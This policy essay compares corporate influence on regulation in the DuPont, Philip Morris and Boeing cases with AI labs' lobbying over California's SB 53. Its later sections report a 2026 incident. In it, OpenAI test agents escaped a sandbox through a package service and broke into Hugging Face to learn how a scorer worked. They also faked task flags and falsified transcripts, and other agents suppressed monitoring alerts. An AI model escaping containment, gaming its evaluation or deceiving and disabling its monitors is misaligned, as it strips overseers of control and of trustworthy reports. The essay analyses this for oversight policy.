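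A company might want its own product banned if it can earn more from the substitute. In a hypothetical case, a company sells 100 tons of a product at $1,000 a ton with a 5% profit margin, and earns $5,000. After a ban, it sells only 50 tons of the substitute, but at $7,000 a ton with a 15% margin, it earns $52,500.

The expiry of DuPont's CFC patents does not explain why the company changed its position in 1986, though some observers have suggested it does. DuPont officials denied that patents had any influence. The company introduced CFCs in the 1930s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so protection for the original chemicals had ended decades before the change. The lack of patent protection can help explain why CFCs earned so little.

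*Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, argues that the company had always intended to control the market for replacements once regulation came. "Always" is hard to reconcile with DuPont's decision to stop funding research on substitutes. The better explanation is that the ozone hole made regulation likely, which made substitutes worth developing. The company's own scientists may also have persuaded its managers that the danger was real. Because the evidence and the commercial incentive changed together, nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

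#### What DuPont's support changed

DuPont's support made it easier for governments to agree, because the largest producer was conceding that substitutes were possible. It also brought European producers closer to accepting limits, which mattered because earlier American restrictions on aerosols had shifted CFC production toward Europe. But DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten, and the company preferred a weakened treaty to a stricter American law. Its influence therefore probably widened the agreement but slowed the first cuts.

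DuPont got only part of what it wanted. It planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. Multinational Monitor (1990) accused the company of preserving its market with a change of name. Congress limited HCFCs that year and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

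In 1986, someone who knew the profit margins on CFCs and the price of the substitutes could have predicted that DuPont would accept a limit on CFCs and later defend HCFCs. They could also have judged whether a limit would help without trusting DuPont, because universities and government agencies had studied the chemistry for 12 years.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

For years American cigarette companies fought efforts by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate them, and in 2000 they won a Supreme Court ruling that the agency had no authority to do so. Philip Morris, the market leader, then backed a law to give the FDA that authority. Its largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Congress passed the law in June 2009.

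Litigation has made millions of pages of the tobacco industry's internal documents public. They show that Philip Morris was planning for regulation while it was still fighting the FDA in court. In 1998 one of its lawyers, Mark Berlind, recommended supporting a new regulatory system that would let adults keep taking the risks of smoking, according to Landman, who writes for the advocacy site PR Watch. A company white paper from that year proposed that the government take responsibility for informing consumers of those risks. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks infer in *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) that the company expected this to reduce its legal liability.

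Reputation was another motive. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* finds from company documents that Philip Morris's poor image was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. Supporting regulation was one way to look responsible. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that in the company's own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

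#### What the company got

Glantz and colleagues describe the law as a compromise between Philip Morris and health organizations, so the company almost certainly influenced it. The law let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, restricted marketing to young people and banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes. It required large graphic warnings and let states regulate cigarette advertising again. But the FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, which fits Berlind's aim of letting adults continue to smoke. The law also left menthol out of the flavor ban and exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from approval. It barred states from setting their own product standards and gave the industry three nonvoting seats on a scientific advisory committee.

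Health groups believed they could not win FDA authority without such concessions. Glantz and colleagues reply that the groups had negotiated the terms when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and didn't ask for more after the 2008 election. They also point out that Congress had banned smoking on airline flights despite the industry's vehement opposition.

#### Health and market share

The law's effect on health is much harder to measure than the Montreal Protocol's effect on ozone. Smoking has declined since 2009, but it was already declining before then, and over the same years cigarette taxes rose, smoke-free laws spread and e-cigarettes became popular. Comparing smoking rates before and after the law would not separate its effect from the earlier trend or these other changes.

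The results of individual provisions are clearer. Tobacco companies sued over the graphic warnings, and a federal appeals court struck down the first version in 2012. The FDA did not propose a menthol ban until 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Glantz and colleagues had predicted in 2009 that the law's procedures would lead to years of lawsuits.

They also predicted that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company already led the market. A newcomer that can't advertise freely and needs approval for a new product will struggle to win smokers from an established brand. The company's market share after 2009 would not prove the prediction right or wrong, since a leader may keep or lose customers for other reasons.

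The public could have gained even if the law did protect the company. Suppose that without the law, Americans would smoke 100 billion cigarettes a year and the market leader's share would fall to 45%. With the law, they would smoke 92 billion and the leader would keep 50%. Smoking would be 8% lower, and the leader would sell 46 billion cigarettes instead of 45 billion.

Earlier tobacco laws had mixed results. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs but barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. The limit on states and cities lasted 44 years, and companies used the labels as a defense when smokers sued them. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio, with the industry's cooperation. The ban also ended the free airtime for antismoking messages, which had affected viewers more than the advertisements did. Someone who knew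 this history and had read the company's documents could have predicted in 2009 that the new law would combine real restrictions with protection for the industry.

### Boeing and the approval of its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. The government has delegated some of the checking to private individuals since at least 1927. Manufacturers wanted more delegation because slow approvals cost them money and could put them behind foreign competitors such as Airbus.

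The industry helped design the system that Boeing later used. FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Delegation System Working Group* (1993), a file that runs to 1998, contains a draft rule from a working group led by a Boeing employee. The draft proposed the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company run a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. The agency adopted a version in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), explaining that its workload was growing faster than its resources and denying that the program amounted to self-certification. Of the 36 commenters, 11 supported the rule and 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions representing FAA staff. One supporter, General Electric's engine division, was pleased that the FAA had kept the spirit of the committee's recommendations.

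Congress pushed for faster certification in a 2012 law. Claims Journal (2019) reports that lobbying by manufacturers, including Boeing, did much to increase the use of company-paid representatives. The law led to a certification committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee, and the FAA used the committee's recommendations to expand delegation.

#### The 737 MAX

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid delays. Larger engines made the MAX less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software (MCAS) that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could activate on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots that it existed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot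 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this test result, and no rule required it to.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA certified the MAX on March 8, 2017. MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to force the nose down repeatedly.

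The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, concluded that the FAA's weak oversight resulted from regulatory capture. They found that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had raised concerns about MCAS inside the company in 2016 but had not passed them on to the agency. Under the earlier system, such engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, but by then they went through company managers. Of the employees in this role who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% reported undue pressure.

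#### How much did Boeing's lobbying contribute?

Lobbying is to blame for the crashes only if it increased delegation, delegation hid the flaw, and the FAA would otherwise have found the flaw. The evidence for the last two is fairly strong. An international review concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have noticed that it could overpower other flight controls. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated it.

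The evidence about lobbying is less direct. The 2005 rule closely followed the industry's proposal, but the FAA was also short of staff, and Congress might have chosen delegation over paying for more engineers even without lobbying. Boeing also withheld information, which could have misled the FAA even if it had done more of the work itself. Other countries delegate too, and the Senate Commerce Committee notes that the death rate among passengers in the United States fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Boeing's influence probably contributed to the conditions that led to the crashes, but the record doesn't show that delegation is always dangerous.

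The most quoted piece of evidence against Boeing is a law passed too late to have caused the approval of the 737 MAX. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) describes provisions in the law that further reduced the government's role in approving aircraft. A former FAA lawyer, quoted in Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), said that the law "mandated regulatory capture." But President Trump signed it in October 2018, 19 months after the FAA had certified the MAX. It does show what Boeing was asking for shortly before the first crash. In December 2020 Congress repealed two of the law's main provisions on delegation and made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA.

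HeraldNet's *FAA's 'cozy' relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout* reports that delegation drew criticism again after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. That accident resulted from faulty assembly, so it is weaker evidence about letting a company approve its own designs.

Officials had several warnings before 2017. In *Aviation Safety* (2004), the congressional watchdog GAO urged the FAA to manage its private representatives better, a year before the FAA expanded the program. In 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA offices were not dealing effectively with representatives who performed poorly. Battery fires grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013, and accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had missed the gap.

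In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, three unions objected in *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* to plans for still more delegation. They warned that a company with large financial incentives would not always judge its own designs correctly. When they asked why the FAA wanted to change a successful system, officials cited Congress, a lack of resources and industry concerns that the agency's involvement was holding up projects. Together, these warnings predicted that a serious flaw could get through certification, though none of them identified MCAS.

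### Which differences matter

| | DuPont | Philip Morris | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial motive** | A market for more expensive substitutes | A better reputation, less liability and a secure lead | Faster and cheaper approval |
| **Independent science** | Strong and improving | Strong on the harm of smoking, weaker on which product changes would reduce it | Almost none on MCAS before the crashes |
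| **Internal evidence** | Producers shared output data, but researchers learned more about DuPont's motives later | Public through litigation before the law passed | Boeing withheld a crucial test result |
| **Regulator's ability to check** | High, because outside scientists could measure the chemicals and the ozone | Limited by the law's own procedures | Low, with about 24 FAA engineers for 1,500 Boeing representatives |
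| **Result** | Good, after a long delay | Mixed | Bad |

All three companies expected to profit, so a commercial motive can't explain why the results differed. DuPont's case resembles the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists," which Maxwell and Briscoe call a coalition of "the green and the greedy." Rejecting every rule that a company stood to gain from would have meant rejecting the Montreal Protocol.

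Disclosing internal evidence helps, but it wasn't enough on its own in Philip Morris's case. Congress could read far more about the company's plans than legislators usually learn, and still gave it much of what it wanted. Disclosure might have saved lives in Boeing's case, because the missing test result concerned the failure that caused the crashes.

The factor that best fits the results is whether there was independent science and a regulator able to use it. DuPont could not control what scientists measured in the atmosphere, so governments tightened the Montreal Protocol when the measurements showed more ozone loss. At Boeing, the people who knew most about MCAS worked for the company, and the FAA had given up much of its chance to learn about it.

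Three chosen cases can't prove that these two conditions produce good results. Even if each of the four conditions in the table were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most three. Other differences may matter as much, such as the fact that DuPont had a replacement product to sell while Philip Morris had no harmless cigarette. The cases are also famous because of their results, and few people write histories of a delegated inspection that worked or a lobbying campaign that changed nothing. The study of thousands of mortgage lenders is better evidence of a general pattern. The three cases are more useful for disproving simple rules, such as that a company's support for regulation is always a trick or always a sign of good faith.

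### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

Critics often compare AI companies with the tobacco industry. Birhane and colleagues used research on tobacco to build their list of capture mechanisms, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* calls the two industries' techniques similar. Some of the similarities are real. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to oppose ingredient disclosure in Massachusetts, so that opposition would look broad and local. AI companies also work through trade associations and outside groups, some of which don't name their donors.

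The 1965 cigarette law is probably the most useful part of the comparison. Congress adopted a weak national rule and barred states from adopting stronger ones, a mistake that took 44 years to undo. A weak federal AI law that blocked stronger state laws could have the same effect, whether or not AI executives are as dishonest as tobacco executives were.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker as an accusation, because companies can use the same tactics without being guilty of the same wrongdoing. The case against the tobacco industry rested on much more than its tactics. In 2006 a federal judge found that the tobacco companies had broken racketeering law, and in 2009 an appeals court agreed that they had knowingly made false statements to deceive. No court has made a comparable finding about the AI labs' lobbying.

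AI companies have also spoken differently about danger than tobacco companies did. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) recounts that Philip Morris denied for decades that nicotine was addictive and publicly admitted it only in 2000. Several AI labs have warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, and David Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the risk. A lab could still conceal a particular test result or incident while warning about AI in general, but showing that would require evidence about the lab itself.

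The remedy used for tobacco is also hard to apply to AI. Under guidelines for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should not let anyone employed by the industry sit on a body that sets tobacco policy. The public loses little by this exclusion, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and independent scientists can buy cigarettes and test them. AI has large benefits as well as risks, and outsiders often can't examine a model before its release unless the lab gives them access. Governments could keep labs off the bodies that write the rules but still require them to testify in public and open their models to independent testers.

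Boeing is a closer comparison for the debate over whether AI evaluators should certify themselves, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, or need a government license, as in the FRONTIER Act. Even a license may not be enough. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing's representatives but too few experienced engineers to supervise them properly.

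## Whether the resulting rules have made AI safer

Labs helped shape several American frontier AI laws, but only California's SB 53 has a record to examine, and that record covers eleven months. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. No one has yet measured whether SB 53 has reduced accidents or dangerous behavior by AI models. The best available test is a single serious incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

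### What SB 53 has produced so far

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, shows that much of what developers must report to the state stays private. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The public can't request any of these documents. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

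Until then, nobody outside the government and the labs can say how many incidents companies have reported. No public record shows a penalty or a whistleblower case under SB 53, and no independent review has estimated its effect on safety.

The safety frameworks that labs publish are SB 53's most visible result, but many would exist without it. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 added a legal duty to follow them, with fines for violations, but no minimum standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

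A lab can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Promises are riskier to make when the state can enforce them, which gives labs a reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. SB 53 may have encouraged this, or competition may have caused it anyway.

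The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. Only the attorney general, not the watchdog, can sue for a penalty under SB 53. When a lab is accused of breaking its own framework, the outcome also depends on how precisely the lab worded its promises.

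The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently don't think the laws are enough. In a letter described by the California State Senate, they asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement, so that the companies would act immediately instead of racing ahead while governments catch up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. The sandbox's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the agents found an unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected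 and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

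The agents' written reasoning helps explain why. In the test, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag," data proving that it had succeeded. Some of these tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers understood, OpenAI had never set up a transcript check.

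This differs from OpenAI's first account, in which the models were looking for the test's answers. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. That is worrying because developers rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did.

Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's limits in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their assignment excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers stated that they had noted any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged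 that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't establish whether OpenAI's new safeguards work.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No public account of the attack describes harm on that scale.

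KQED reported that the law covers only incidents with such harm and expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. The text is somewhat broader, because it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit that behavior, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the falsified transcripts made the incident reportable. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, on a small scale, and that this did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

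A later discovery fits the definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Because the agents were doing work for the company, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for tests.

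It is unknown whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, which may or may not include the Office of Emergency Services. Because incident reports are confidential, citizens can't check whether the company complied in the most widely publicized AI incident since the law took effect. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could help criminals copy the attack, but the state could confirm that a report exists without publishing it.

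### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) had announced a demand for information in October. According to news accounts, the complaint makes two claims under laws that apply to businesses generally. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people.

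The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint describes one incident in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent gained access to private data on Australian government websites.

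OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

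The suit gives some support to Dickinson's argument for relying on general law, because the state could act without showing that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. SB 53 made this easier by stating that its duties add to those in other laws. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the fines it seeks are small. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, at $2,500 per violation, it would fine each defendant $200,000.

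The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court order changing how the company operates. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could also produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep that evidence out of public view.

### Would a provision that companies opposed have prevented it?

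Critics of the labs could cite the attack as proof that lobbying made people less safe, but they would have to identify a provision that companies opposed or removed and explain how it would have stopped the agents.

The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 could not have prevented the agents' escape, because they would not have begun until 2030. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which New York removed from the RAISE Act, probably would not have prevented it either, because the agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test, not from a released product.

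The vetoed bill SB 1047 is a stronger candidate, because its original text would have let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor to cut back this power, and OpenAI opposed even the weaker version. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Managers might have listened to those researchers sooner if they could have been sued for such a gap. But the bill dealt with catastrophes, and managers might not have thought a hacking test in a sandbox could lead to one.

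A duty to report every escape, harmful or not, could also have helped by making the June incident in Australia a warning. But for the report to prevent the attack, four things would have had to go right in a few weeks: the law covered the June incident (an assumed 90% chance), OpenAI noticed and reported it in time (50%), officials then demanded changes before the July test (20%), and those changes closed the agents' route out (50%). Together, these give a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4.5%, chance of prevention. These numbers are guesses, and they leave out the possibility that a lab takes more care because it must report failures. Still, they illustrate why a reporting rule is more likely to inform the public than to stop a particular attack.

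The rule most relevant to the incident is a duty to monitor models during training and testing, which SB 53 did not include. In August 2026, the month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to add one (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). No public document shows that a company got this rule removed from an earlier draft, but industry resistance may have kept anyone from proposing it. KQED reports that legislators softened SB 53 to overcome such resistance, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said he had worked hard to write a bill the governor would sign.

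Even monitoring might not have been enough. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A stricter law could plausibly have made the attack less likely or helped OpenAI notice it earlier, but there is little basis for saying that the attack happened because a company got a particular clause removed.

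### Did the labs act as they advocated?

A lab that asks for a rule can show it is sincere by following the rule before it has to. OpenAI's conduct after the attack is partly consistent with its requests. When it asked for the monitoring rule, it had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California refused, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September OpenAI said it had expanded monitoring during some training and evaluations and better isolated its research systems. It had also invited the METR and Redwood researchers back twice to have their questions answered and gaps in their data filled, although their findings were bound to embarrass the company.

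OpenAI has been less welcoming to outside critics. In 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from the company at his home. Calvin worked for Encode, an advocacy group that had helped draft SB 53. He said the subpoena demanded his communications about the bill with California lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company was gathering evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk and had never opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

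#### The three dismissals

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. Two days later, the company told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that it could support mandatory outside verification. About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

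Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied having shared the company's intellectual property.

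OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company said the researchers' misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

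Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw it. A company can sincerely want audits and still dismiss someone who mishandles secrets. But the dismissals could weaken future audits even if they were justified. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who volunteer information missing from the documents, and employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may volunteer less.

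SB 53 offers limited help here. It protects safety staff who disclose serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so a conversation with METR might not be protected. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Extending this protection to conversations with approved auditors would be a small change, and a lab that wants mandatory audits should have little reason to oppose it.

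#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules for years, and in November 2026 it delayed its own work though no law required it to. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2," Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Such delays can make a lab lose customers and its lead over competitors, so they are better evidence of sincerity than endorsing a bill that requires what the lab already does.

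The effect on AI development is probably small. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate measures only timing, though. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let its agents escape, the delay could prevent an accident without slowing AI progress.

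The delay is also in tension with the bill Anthropic drafted, which would have let evaluators certify themselves. The company may be more willing to restrain itself than to let a government agency restrain it, and its conflicts with the Trump administration would make that understandable. But the public can't rely on self-restraint the way it could rely on government restrictions, because Anthropic can end its pause whenever it chooses.

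A lab's sincerity helps predict whether it will keep supporting a rule once the rule becomes expensive, but it isn't evidence that the rule works. A lab could pay for a thorough annual audit of its compliance with its own framework and pass, while its agents escaped through a package service that the framework didn't mention. DuPont had mixed motives for supporting limits on CFCs, but the limits still protected the ozone layer because they cut production of the chemicals that were depleting it.

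### Measuring whether a rule reduces incidents

The figure of 80 losses of control can't show whether OpenAI is more or less careful than its competitors. Nobody has published the number of test runs that produced the figure, or a comparable figure for another lab. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July hacking tests alone. A lab that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

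New reporting rules make this problem worse at first. Suppose that labs have 100 incidents in the year before a rule and disclose 10% of them, so the public hears of 10. The next year, the rule reduces incidents to 60 and labs report half, so the public hears of 30. Reported incidents have tripled even though actual incidents fell by 40%. California's first annual summary, due in January, will have no earlier official count to compare with, so nobody will be able to tell from the count, whether high or low, if SB 53 works.

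Researchers would need at least the following to do better:

- A rate of incidents per million agent runs, with the same definition at every lab and including escapes that hurt nobody.
- A shared scale of severity. METR (2026) rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and by what it did to hide this.
- The time between the start of an incident and its discovery, and who discovered it. At Hugging Face, the victim noticed before the developer did.
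- An independent check of a random sample of each lab's transcripts, to estimate how many incidents the lab missed or didn't report.

Investigators would need more access than most labs now give them. The Decoder reports that METR's proposals include complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to rerun every model involved, and searches of training data to see how often similar behavior occurred there.

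Linking a change in the rate to a particular legal provision is harder still. Comparing incident rates before and after a provision takes effect would be more useful than comparing states, because a lab generally trains and tests a model once and offers it everywhere. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a year after the rest of its law, so researchers could measure incident rates for at least a year beforehand and see whether they change once the audits start. They could also compare labs just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, though there may be too few of either for a reliable result. The most direct evidence would be dated internal records showing that a lab added a safeguard because a provision required it, and logs showing that the safeguard later stopped an agent that would otherwise have escaped.
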